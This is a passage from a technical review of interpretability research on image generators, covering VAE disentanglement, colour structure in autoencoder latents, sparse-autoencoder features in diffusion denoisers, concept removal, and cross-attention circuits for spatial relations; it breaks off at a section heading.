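The β-VAE did far worse on tables than on dSprites, with an average effect strength of 0.043 compared with 0.133. On Adult Income, a table of census records, its effect strength was only 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the standard VAE, and its reconstruction error was twice as large. That error was the same to three decimal places in all three runs, as one would expect if the decoder ignored the code and always produced the same average record.

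This looks like the case in the linear example where β is so large that every latent shuts down. Roy and colleagues suggest that columns in a table share less information than neighbouring pixels do. Moving a shape changes hundreds of pixels, so a latent for its position can remove a lot of reconstruction error, whereas a latent for someone's education may improve the reconstruction of only a few columns. A value of β that suits images can therefore be much too high for tables.

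Across all 75 models, effect strength had a correlation of −0.89 with reconstruction error, so it largely measures how well the whole network works. Roy and colleagues argue that poor reconstruction is how the bottleneck operates, and that smaller differences between the architectures remain after they adjust for it. That is a fair defence of the β-VAE result, but a measure so closely tied to reconstruction error is a poor guide to any finer structure.

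Modularity was also lower on tables, by about 50 per cent according to the abstract but by 26 per cent according to the averages in the paper (0.092 for tables and 0.125 for dSprites). The comparison is rather weak, partly because the only image dataset was dSprites, whose factors are independent by design, while table columns such as age and occupation are related. Also, when the team assigned columns and pixels to groups at random, average modularity across all the models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score doesn't depend on meaningful groups.

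The mediation test failed to distinguish between layers. In every network, holding any one layer at its original values blocked the entire effect of a changed input, because the input could affect the latent code only through that layer. The test can therefore be useful only in encoders with parallel paths.

### The autoencoders inside image generators

Developers also use the name VAE for the autoencoder that compresses pictures for a denoiser, but it differs from the networks above in two important ways.

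According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026), developers train these autoencoders with a KL penalty weight, β, of around 10⁻⁶ and add losses that reward realistic detail. At that weight, an active latent with a KL of 2.3 nats adds about 0.000002 to the loss, so the penalty puts hardly any pressure on the model to shut latents down.

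The code is also a grid, not a short list. In FLUX, each grid position corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels (*Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, 2025). Each position has one number per channel, with four channels in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16 in FLUX.1 and 32 in FLUX.2. An object's location is therefore represented by where its information lies in the grid, not by a single number, as it might be in a VAE for dSprites.

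Most findings about these codes concern colour. Arias, Solà and colleagues (2025), in *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models*, encoded 300 plain coloured images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and averaged each channel over the grid. Three principal components accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. One followed brightness and drew mainly on channels 1 and 2. The other two drew mainly on channels 3 and 4 and arranged hues in a circle, with one axis from green to magenta and the other from blue to orange.

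The team then encoded 80 grey patterns and set some of the channels to zero before decoding. They measured the structural similarity to the original that each channel recovered alone, as a percentage of the similarity achieved with all four. Channel 1 recovered 72 per cent and channel 4 recovered 56, while channels 2 and 3 recovered less than 5 per cent each. Channel 4 therefore carries shape as well as colour. The information is partly redundant, since channels 2, 3 and 4 together recovered 71 per cent without channel 1. But even the full code reached a similarity of only 0.49, where 1 means identical. These artificial patterns were therefore a hard case for the autoencoder, and the percentages may not hold for photographs.

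In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) found a similar structure in FLUX.1. The codes of 400 plain coloured images lay in a three-dimensional space, with lightness along one axis, hue as the angle around it and saturation as the distance from it. Plain colours have only three degrees of freedom, so the orderly layout is more informative than the number of dimensions. From the positions of only eight colours, the team built a formula that could change the colours of a half-finished picture, and could read them without running the decoder. The colour directions therefore affect the output and are not just correlated with it.

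Plain images can't show how colour and shape combine, so Santamaria and colleagues used photographs. They added a constant to one channel at every position in the grid and decoded the result. Small changes shifted the colours without changing the content, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. This held for five autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. Changing a single channel usually shifted a mixture of colours, and several channels could shift the image towards the same colour. The three axes of brightness and opposing hues appeared only after the team combined the channels.

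The team used these axes to steer generation by measuring an object's colour partway through and moving the code towards the requested value. With FLUX, this produced the right colour 81 per cent of the time on one set of precisely specified colours, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier method and 6 per cent for the unaltered model. On a second set, it succeeded 43 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the earlier method, at 48 per cent. Large corrections distorted the object, as expected if colour and shape share channels.

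Santamaria and colleagues also trained small autoencoders with only three channels, which gives a direct test of the PCA explanation. In the VAE, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opposing hues. Rolínek and colleagues' theory predicts this, because these are the main directions in which colours vary in photographs. But the channels of a plain autoencoder, with no noise and no KL penalty, aligned with the same directions. The theory doesn't explain this, and the plain autoencoders that Rolínek and colleagues tested showed no such alignment. Something other than the encoder's noise must also be able to align a code with the natural axes of the data, at least for colour.

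## What does a denoiser represent, and at which step of generation?

A GAN or a VAE generates an image from one latent code, so researchers know where to start looking for meaningful directions. A diffusion model has no obvious equivalent of that code, and its denoiser computes new activations at every step, so researchers have to find out both where and when information appears.

### Early evidence from the U-Net

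Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to image generators, they mostly studied the U-Net's narrow middle layer. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named this layer h-space in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. They reported that adding the same vector there changed different images in the same way, that a longer vector had a stronger effect, that image quality was preserved, and that the vector worked at different denoising steps.

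Their edits depended on a change to the sampling procedure. In a common deterministic sampler, each step uses the predicted noise ε twice. It first estimates the clean image, x̂₀ = (x_t − s·ε)/a, and then mixes this estimate with ε in the next step's proportions, a′ and s′:

x_next = a′·x̂₀ + s′·ε.

Suppose a = 0.6 and s = 0.8 at the current step, and a′ = 0.64 and s′ = 0.768 at the next. If an edit changes ε by δ, the first term changes by −0.853δ and the second by +0.768δ, so the two changes nearly cancel, leaving −0.085δ. Kwon and colleagues used the edited prediction only in the first term, which makes the change about ten times as large. According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), they did this only during a limited interval of steps, when high-level content forms. Editing only the first term helps but isn't essential,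 since *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) added smiles to faces without doing so, using vector arithmetic in the same layer.

In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the U-Net's feature maps to find directions in which to edit the noisy image, then moved the image itself along those directions at chosen steps.

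Also in 2023, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg trained linear probes on Stable Diffusion's activations to predict how far away each part of the scene was and which parts belonged to the main object. The probes worked even at early steps, when the half-finished picture still looked mostly like noise. They then altered the activations until the probe placed the object somewhere else, and the object tended to appear there in the finished picture. This suggested that the denoiser used the information, although a probe's direction can overlap with others that affect the picture more.

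*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that the U-Net's shortcuts carry information around the middle layer, so no single layer contains everything that determines the picture. Steering the middle layer's activations (h-space) can also give less stable results than steering the representation of the prompt, as *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) found in tests with coloured shapes, such as a red triangle behind a green square.

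### Why broad shapes come first

Diffusion models form the broad shapes of a picture before its details, largely because of the statistics of images. A picture can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves, with a few cycles across the picture, describe the horizon or the outline of a house, and high-frequency waves describe fur or brickwork. In natural images the power of these waves falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of their frequency, whereas random noise has the same power at every frequency. Adding noise therefore hides fine detail first, and a model removing the noise can recover that detail only after the broad shapes.

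At frequency f, the ratio of image power to noise power is

R(f) = a²P(f)/s²,

where P(f) is the power in the clean image. The best linear estimate can recover a share R/(1 + R) of the variation at that frequency. Take P(f) = 1,000/f², measured so that pure noise has power 1, and let a² + s² = 1.

| Weight of the image, a² | Recoverable at 2 cycles | Recoverable at 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 0.4% |
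| 0.50 | 99.6% | 29% |
| 0.90 | almost 100% | 78% |

When the mixture is almost all noise, a denoiser can estimate most of a broad shape but hardly any fine texture. At the halfway point, the broad shape is nearly certain but most of the texture is still undetermined. Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed grid rather than to pixels, so the calculation applies only to the extent that the grid preserves the picture's layout and spectrum.

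The argument is about what any method could recover from the noisy data, so it should apply to both U-Nets and diffusion transformers. It doesn't explain when a network represents concepts such as "dog" or "cartoon", because they aren't frequencies.

With a deterministic sampler, the final composition could be predictable even at the first step, when a is close to zero and the noisy input doesn't yet contain any picture. The prompt and the starting noise together determine the final picture. The starting noise has random light and dark regions, and the denoiser presumably responds to the broadest of them as faint evidence of a layout.

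### Composition, then style

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate sparse autoencoders for the start, middle and end of a 50-step run, at three blocks in and around the middle of the U-Net. To label the features, they generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used a segmentation model to outline the objects. They named a feature after an object if the feature's active region matched the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. For new prompts, they used the labels of the most active features at each position to predict where every object would appear.

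Across 5,000 prompts, features from the middle block at the first step predicted the final outlines with an average IoU of about 0.26, even though the denoiser's estimate of the clean image showed nothing recognisable then. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the run and then levelled off. Later features also became more specific. At the halfway point, the predicted outline of a church included its doors and windows, but by the end it left them out, probably because doors and windows had acquired their own features.

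An IoU of 0.26 is not high. A mask covering the whole picture would score 0.25 for an object that fills a quarter of it, and the paper's main text doesn't compare the predictions with such a baseline. The interventions are better evidence that early activations affect the layout.

The team tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and subtracting them elsewhere. In a second test, they added a feature for cartoons, beach scenes or paintings at every position. They made all these interventions in the middle block.

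| Stage | Confining an object to one quarter | Adding a style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The object moves to the chosen quarter | The composition changes, but the style does not appear |
| Middle | Objects stay where they are, with some distortion | The style changes and the layout stays |
| Final | Only small details change | Only fine texture changes |

In the middle stage, the team strengthened the "book" features in the top left of a picture that already had a large book elsewhere. The large book stayed, and a teacup in the top left became a book. The same features could place an object early in generation, but by the middle stage they could only change what was already at a given position.

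Tinaz and colleagues conclude that the composition is final by the middle of generation. That is probably right for this model, but a failed intervention in the network's middle block is weak evidence for it. By that step the noisy picture already shows the layout, and the shortcuts carry it around the block to the later layers. The team needed strong interventions even at early steps, and suspected that information was leaking around the block. A diffusion transformer has no such shortcuts, so repeating the experiment there would help to show whether the intervention failed because the composition was final or because the shortcuts bypassed it.

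The early failure of the style features is hard to interpret, because the early counterpart of the "cartoon" feature may not have represented cartoons. The team chose the style features at the halfway point, then looked for the features with the most similar labels at other stages. Those labels are lists of objects, which don't describe a cartoon style well.

### A similar order across layers

When SDXL Turbo produces a picture in one step, it has no later steps for adding the style, but Surkov and colleagues found a similar progression across its layers. The model's U-Net contains 11 transformer blocks that read the prompt. The team switched off each block in turn and selected the four with the largest effects: one in the shrinking half (down.2.1), one in the middle (mid.0) and two in the expanding half (up.0.0 and up.0.1).

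They trained a sparse autoencoder on each block's update (its output minus its input), so the features describe what the block adds rather than what passes through it. Each update is a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, so 1.5 million prompts gave 384 million training vectors per block. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features.

The table below compares the four blocks. The similarity score is the average CLIP similarity between pictures that strongly activate the same feature or neuron. For comparison, random pictures scored 0.57 and pictures made from the same prompt scored 0.89. The last two columns show how much strengthening a feature changed the colours inside and outside its active region.

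| Block | Apparent role | Similarity, features | Similarity, neurons | Change inside | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 | 129 | 106 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 | 60 | 30 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 | 89 | 37 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 | 99 | 35 |

Strengthening a feature in down.2.1 changed the whole picture almost as much as the region where it was active, which is consistent with the block controlling composition. Features in the two blocks in the expanding half had much more local effects. In a picture of a sloth dressed as a professor at a barbecue party, switching off one down.2.1 feature removed the strings of lights in the background, and changing another altered the type of suit. Features in up.0.1 affected lighting, shadows and the texture of the fur.

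For down.2.1, GPT-4o wrote a caption for each feature from the pictures that activated it. The team then generated pictures from an empty prompt with one feature switched on at a time. These had an average CLIP similarity of 0.19 to the feature's caption, compared with 0.21 for pictures that naturally activated the feature and 0.12 for random ones. This is good evidence that the captions describe what the features do, but they are less accurate about when the features are active. The feature was active somewhere in only 60 per cent of pictures generated from prompts that resembled its caption, compared with 6 per cent for random prompts.

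RIEBench, the team's editing test, transfers features from one run to another. For the pig and the bunny, it takes features from the pig's region and adds them to the run that is generating the bunny. To choose them, the team scored each feature by

(its share of all feature activation in the pig) − (its share in the bunny).

If a snout feature accounts for 4 per cent of the total activation in the pig and 0.5 per cent in the bunny, it scores 0.035. Across the 296 prompt pairs, transferring SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than transferring neurons did, for the same amount of change to the picture. This held in every category of edit except deleting objects, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

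Features from up.0.1 were selected most often for changes of colour, material, background and style, and those from up.0.0 for most other edits. Features from down.2.1 were rarely selected, even though that block had the strongest effect when the team intervened by hand. This is probably because the selection score measures differences between the two pictures in a pair and can miss what they share. Both pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they already share a composition.

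The order of the layers also matches the order in which their features take effect during generation. When Surkov and colleagues used the same features in the original SDXL over 25 steps, those from up.0.1 started to take effect later than those from down.2.1.

Moving to the original model required one adjustment. It runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

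ε = ε_empty + w(ε_prompt − ε_empty).

If a feature shifts both predictions by δ, the difference between them doesn't change and the result shifts only by δ. Adding the feature only to the prompted pass shifts the result by wδ, and adding it there while subtracting it from the empty pass shifts the result by (2w − 1)δ. With w = 7, the three shifts are δ, 7δ and 13δ. This fits what the team saw with a tiger-texture feature, which had no visible effect when they added it to both passes, even at double strength, and worked best when it had opposite signs in the two passes. So an intervention can fail because of the sampling procedure even when the feature is well chosen.

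### One dictionary for many steps

A sparse autoencoder for a language model normally describes a layer under one set of conditions, but a denoiser's layer receives almost pure noise at early steps and an almost finished picture at late ones. Suppose the activation along a direction for edges averages 2 at early steps and 10 at late ones. A sparse autoencoder with a fixed threshold of 5 would detect edges at nearly every position late in generation and at none early on, whatever the picture contained.

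Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, addressed this by giving the autoencoder the denoising step. Before encoding an activation x, they compute

x_mod = x · (1 + scale) + shift,

where scale and shift depend on the step. They took the starting values for both from the diffusion transformer's own layers, which make a similar adjustment. In the edge example, suitable values would bring the early and late activations into the same range, and one threshold would then serve for both.

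They tested the method on all 28 layers of PixArt, a diffusion transformer. Adding information about the generation step reduced the average squared error on new data by about a fifth, from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstructed activations only from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions improved cosine similarity more, from 0.935 to 0.962, even without the step. Good reconstruction is also less impressive here than it would be with a very sparse code. If the reported sparsity of 5 per cent refers to the dictionary of 73,728 entries, the method uses about 3,700 entries at once to describe a vector of 4,608 numbers.

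The step is therefore useful information, but a dictionary can work without it. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained one autoencoder on all 50 steps of a Stable Diffusion run without giving it the step as input, and it still worked on runs of 100 steps. Many of its features still specialised in time, with some active mostly at early steps and others from the middle onwards. The early ones marked regions of objects or background, but Cywiński and Deja found them hard to interpret in detail. Tinaz and colleagues' separate autoencoders avoid mixing the steps, but their features then have to be matched between dictionaries.

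Autoencoders trained on large diffusion transformers can also end up with mostly dead features, which are almost never active. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on FLUX.1, which has 12 billion parameters. At first more than 99 per cent of the features were dead, even though the autoencoders could explain over 60 per cent of the variance. Most of the variation in FLUX.1's activations lies along a few dozen directions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, explaining an extra 2 per cent of the variance along the first reduces the total error more than reconstructing the second perfectly. Training therefore devotes nearly all the features to the high-variance directions.

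Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance, which reduced the share of dead features to below 30 per cent. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the features that appear depend partly on the researchers' choice of scale. A direction with little variance could be important or irrelevant to later layers, and rescaling treats both cases alike.

Their interventions in FLUX.1 worked only when they fit what the rest of the network was already producing. A feature for anime style changed a picture made from the prompt "A cartoon" but not one made from "A person". Similarly, Bau and colleagues could insert doors into a wall but not into the sky. Steering FLUX.1 at all seven steps introduced visible flaws, so the team used only the first five. Subtracting features mostly removed small details.

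### Removing a concept

Removing a concept is a harder test than adding one, because any route the intervention misses can still produce the concept. Cywiński and Deja tested removal on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark's version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. They ranked features much as RIEBench does, by comparing each feature's share of activation with and without the concept. For dogs, many of the top features represented recognisable parts such as ears and paws.

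Whenever a selected feature's activation exceeded its average, they multiplied it by a negative number. This pushes the picture away from the concept, while setting the activation to zero would only remove the feature's contribution. They then used a classifier to measure how often the concept was gone and how often other concepts survived. The comparison method is SalUn, which changes selected weights by further training.

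| Method and target | Target removed | Others of the same kind kept | Concepts of the other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| SalUn, styles | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

SAeUron was clearly better for styles, and SalUn was better for objects on all three measures. This may be because a style consists largely of repeated local texture, while an object has parts, an outline and a place in the scene, so more features and layers contribute to it. SAeUron also had trouble with removing a concept while keeping a similar one, and with abstract concepts that have no distinctive appearance. It adds only about 2 per cent to the running time.

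The negative multipliers can also damage the image, which these percentages don't measure. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after interventions of this kind and found that the interventions spread the values well beyond their normal range. When the target was horses, strong multipliers produced severe visual flaws and weak ones left parts of the horse in the image. If success means only that a classifier no longer recognises a horse, a ruined picture counts as a success just as a clean field does.

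Cassano and colleagues therefore used the features only to find the horse. Wherever a horse feature was more active than average, they replaced the whole activation vector with one from a position in the same picture that showed no horse. Every vector then came from the model's normal operation. Their best average score on the benchmark was 95.3 per cent, which they report as a 3.8 per cent improvement over the best earlier sparse-autoencoder method for removing objects. They also no longer had to search for a multiplier for each concept.

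The features evidently located the horse well. But overwriting a position removes everything represented there, including the lighting and background, so the successful replacement doesn't show that the horse feature's direction produced the horse.

### Are these the model's own features?

A feature can be easy to recognise and useful for steering even if the network doesn't compute with it. Suppose a later layer responds to a direction u, and an autoencoder has learned a feature f at an angle of 60 degrees to u, with both vectors of length 1. Adding 2f shifts the activations along u by 2 × cos 60° = 1, as much as adding u itself. The picture changes as expected, so an experimenter could mistake f for the feature the model uses. The rest of 2f, with a length of about 1.7, is unrelated to the concept and may cause some of the side effects.

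*Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple methods for steering language models, treats the autoencoders' features as linear probes without known labels. This view is also useful for interpreting the results on image generators. It explains why the features are good detectors, but the usual caution about probes also applies, since a feature can detect information that the model doesn't use.

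In Surkov and colleagues' tests, features were more specific than neurons or principal components, and the principal components scored no higher than 0.66 in down.2.1. So the training finds something that these other ways of dividing up the activations miss. But copying a block's entire update from one run to the other, a much simpler intervention, was also highly effective at editing. As more features were transferred, the result approached that of copying the whole update, apart from the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The advantage of features is that a researcher can transfer only some of them.

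Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, found much the same with a single feature. They trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers and set 1,000 editing tasks, such as turning a dress red. Steering with one feature achieved up to 86 per cent of the improvement from a dense vector computed from the activations of both the original and the desired picture. That is a strong result for a single feature, although the team chose the best steering strength for each task after seeing the outcomes. They also found that an autoencoder could reconstruct activations accurately while using little of its dictionary, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good set of features.

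Shabalin and colleagues also built a dictionary with ITDA, a method that stores selected activations from the data and describes new ones as combinations of them. In an automatic test, a vision-language model wrote explanations of the entries and then tried to apply them to new pictures. The ITDA entries scored about as interpretable as the sparse autoencoders' features, and both scored above most neurons. But the stored activations tended to represent colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. This raises a more basic doubt, because if two dictionaries describe the same layer about equally well in different terms, interpretability scores can't identify which of them, if either, matches how the network itself divides up what it represents.

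Random dictionaries provide a stricter control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. These findings concern the method in general, not image generators. The nearest result for a denoiser comes from Cywiński and Deja, who found that even randomly chosen features from their trained dictionary identified objects far better than chance. The full control, with random directions in place of trained ones, would take few resources to run on RIEBench. Until someone runs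 it, it is hard to know how much of the features' success comes from training.

These problems only slightly weaken the findings about timing. Those findings compare steps, so if early interventions move objects and later ones change only the style, the difference is informative even when the directions are imperfect. The problems cast more doubt on claims about individual features. Choosing features by how active they are on a concept also misses some relevant ones. Mazur and colleagues traced connections in FLUX.1 and found features that shape a concept without being active where it appears, and others that suppress a competing concept.

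## How does a prompt decide which object goes where?

The prompts "a red square above a blue circle" and "a blue circle above a red square" contain the same words but describe different pictures. To draw either one correctly, a text-to-image model has to use word order, match each colour to the right shape and turn "above" into a position on the canvas. Features from a sparse autoencoder can show that a denoiser represents a square, but not how the prompt led the model to place it at the top.

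### How words reach the picture

In a U-Net, and in diffusion transformers such as PixArt, words affect the picture through cross-attention. Let xᵢ be the activation vector at image position i and tⱼ the vector for word j. An attention head uses learned matrices to compute a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ for the position, and a key kⱼ = W_K tⱼ and a value vⱼ = W_V tⱼ for the word. The weight that position i gives to word j is

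Mᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d),

where d is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all the words in the prompt. The head then adds W_O Σⱼ Mᵢⱼvⱼ to position i, where W_O is one more learned matrix.

Suppose the prompt has only two words, "bear" and "bird", and their scaled scores at some position are 2 and 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, so the position receives mostly the value for "bear". The query-key product determines how much each position takes from a word, and the value-output product, W_O W_V tⱼ, determines what the word contributes.

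For any one word, the weights at all positions form a map of the picture. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed that in Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, the map for "bear" roughly covers the bear. To test whether the maps affect the layout, they generated a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to another kind of cake and reused the maps from the first run. The new cake kept the old composition, whereas reusing only the random seed gave a completely different one. The maps could also override the prompt. When the researchers changed "bicycle" to "car" but kept the old maps at every step, the model still produced a bicycle.

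The maps therefore influence the layout, but they also reflect the layout the picture already has, because they are computed from queries that come from the half-finished picture as well as from the words.

In *What the DAAM* (2022), Tang, Liu and colleagues added up each word's attention maps over all the heads, layers and steps of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and compared the totals with hand-drawn outlines. For common objects in realistic prompts, the average IoU was 65 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a mask covering the whole picture and 84 per cent for the best network trained for segmentation. The maps for adjectives spread far beyond the nouns they described, and changing only the adjective altered the whole scene. The prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" produced only one of the two animals, and the maps of two nouns tended to overlap more when the model left one out. Adding up all the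 heads mixes useful ones with irrelevant ones, so *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only the heads most relevant to a concept.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have no separate cross-attention. They put text tokens and image positions into one sequence, and all of them can attend to each other. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) divides the attention weights into blocks and finds that one of the blocks linking text and image behaves much like cross-attention in a U-Net. *ConceptAttention* (2025) gets sharper maps of where each word applies in FLUX by comparing the attention outputs for words and image positions instead of their queries and keys. *Seg4Diff* (2025) finds that certain layers in Stable Diffusion 3 match words to regions particularly well, and that disturbing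 those layers produces pictures that no longer fit the prompt.

### Tracing knowledge to a layer

Attention maps show which part of the picture a word is linked to, but not which layers the model needs to draw what the word refers to. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) looked for those layers in Stable Diffusion with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The clean run used a prompt such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh", which removed the style. They then patched in the clean run's activations one layer at a time, at every denoising step. If the style returned, as measured by CLIP, they counted the layer as causal.

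In the U-Net, the causal layers were widely spread and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, in which image positions exchange information, restored style but not objects, colours or actions. A cross-attention layer in the middle restored actions. Most cross-attention layers restored nothing, which is surprising because cross-attention maps strongly affected the layout in Imagen.

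The test itself probably explains much of this. Copying one cross-attention layer repairs only one of the many points where the prompt enters, so the corrupted words still enter at the others. Copying a self-attention or convolutional layer at every step brings in content from the clean picture. Some layers could restore the picture even when the team added noise to the entire prompt. The wide spread may therefore reflect where the picture's content is present more than where the network stores its knowledge of Van Gogh.

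In the text encoder, CLIP, by contrast, only one place restored the picture: the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh". Basu and colleagues then edited that layer's output matrix with a formula similar to the one for rewriting a GAN's layer. The edit took less than a second and could remove a style or replace a former president with the current one. The same edit to any of the other 11 layers had no useful effect, which is good evidence that the location matters.

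But in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no such location in two newer models: SDXL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They concluded that it appears only when a model relies on a single CLIP encoder.

They therefore tried another test, giving a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute and the rest the full prompt. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, changing the prompt for three layers starting at layer 45 removed an artist's style, and changing it for five starting at layer 15 removed objects. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough for style. In DeepFloyd, knowledge of the same type had no fixed location. Layers starting at layer 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, and layers starting at layer 12 controlled who appeared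 as the US president.

Cross-attention layers looked unimportant in 2023, when the test was whether a single layer is sufficient, and decisive in 2024, when the test was whether a few layers are necessary.

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* applied the second kind of test to transformers. To choose the layers, it measured how much each word adds to each position,

cᵢⱼ = ‖Σₕ Mᵢⱼʰ W_Oʰ vⱼʰ‖,

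where h runs over the heads. This improves on attention weights because it includes the size of the contribution. With a single head, a word with a weight of 0.9 and a contribution vector of length 0.1 adds 0.09, less than a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1.

Giving a neutral prompt to the four highest-ranked blocks of PixArt-α removed the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists tested, though removing Van Gogh's took around 12 blocks. In FLUX, information about copyrighted characters, places and celebrities was concentrated in fewer blocks than information about animals.

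None of these studies traced spatial relations. The 2023 team left viewpoint and counting out of its main analysis because the model often got them wrong, and spatial relations pose the same problem. Finding an important layer doesn't explain what the layer computes. In February 2025, Lin and colleagues still described extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem.

### A circuit for "above"

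In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) avoided the problem of unreliable models by training small ones on a task they could learn. Each picture shows two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions, such as "red square is above blue circle", cover eight relations (above, below, left, right and the four diagonals) in several phrasings, and often omit the colours. The shapes are plain enough that simple image-processing code can find them and check their positions without a vision-language model.

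The largest network has 12 layers with 12 cross-attention heads each, and divides the picture into an 8 by 8 grid. The team trained one version with text vectors from T5, which gives each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. They trained another with a fixed, random vector for each word plus a signal for its position in the sentence, so a word's vector contains no information about the other words.

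The random-vector network placed the objects correctly in 84 per cent of pictures and the T5 network in 81 per cent. Nearly all the failures involved wrong shapes or colours. When both objects were right, each network placed them correctly about 99 per cent of the time. Without the word-order signal, the random-vector network's accuracy fell to 21 per cent, a quarter of its previous level, as one would expect if it guessed both which colour belonged to which shape and which object came first.

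To find the heads responsible, the team had to search over ten million attention maps. They grouped image positions by object and words by type, and gave each head a score at each step,

Σᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ,

where aᵢ picks out the positions of one object and bⱼ picks out one type of word, such as relation words. Averaging over the steps leaves one number per head, so a 12 by 12 table summarises every link between, say, the first object and the relation words. The team calls this summary an attention synopsis.

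In the random-vector network, a single head dominated that table. This was L2H8, head 8 in layer 2, counting from zero. It was active from the first step, when the canvas contained only noise, so its queries could not depend on any visible object. They depend mainly on pᵢ, a fixed vector that marks each position on the grid. If r is the vector for a relation word, the score at position i is roughly

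(W_Q pᵢ) · (W_K r).

Wang, Fan and Pan computed this product directly from the weights. For "above", it was highest at the top of the canvas and fell smoothly towards the bottom. The map for "below and right" was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

At each position, the softmax is taken over the words of the prompt, so this gradient sets how much each position attends to the relation word. Suppose the score for "above" is 2 at the top, 0 in the middle and −2 at the bottom, and the rest of the prompt counts as one word with a score of 0. The weights for "above" are then 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. The head adds the same value-output vector, W_O W_V r, at every position, scaled by these weights. The added vector acts as a tag, strong at the top and weak at the bottom, that marks where the first object should go.

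The second head, L4H3, connects each object's positions with the word for its shape, whatever the relation. Its query includes the tag from L2H8, so the query-key product for "square" is high where the tag is strong. The value-output product then adds information about squares there, and the network draws a square. The word-order signal in the keys presumably matches the tag to the first shape word instead of the second. L4H3 is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14, after L2H8 has begun to mark the canvas.

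Two ablations support this account. Removing L2H8's attention to relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent, and removing L4H3's attention to shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. Ablating other heads in the same way had little effect.

The fall to 33 per cent may leave the score close to chance. The paper's main measure counts "above" as correct whenever the first object is more than eight pixels higher, even if it is also far to one side, so two shapes placed at random would be correct about 30 per cent of the time, averaged over the eight relations. The smaller fall in shape accuracy suggests that other heads also carry information about shape.

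The ablations show that both heads matter, but not that one depends on the other. To test this, the team gave L4H3 an artificial input made only of the position vectors and L2H8's output. L4H3 then attended to "square" from the tagged positions, but it showed no clear pattern without L2H8's output. This makes the two heads a circuit rather than separately important parts, although the test bypassed everything that normally happens between them.

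The account is less complete for the second object, whose positions attend to the relation word through several heads. Similar relation heads appeared in two smaller networks. The smallest network, with three layers, had no such heads and almost never placed the objects correctly.

### The same task with T5

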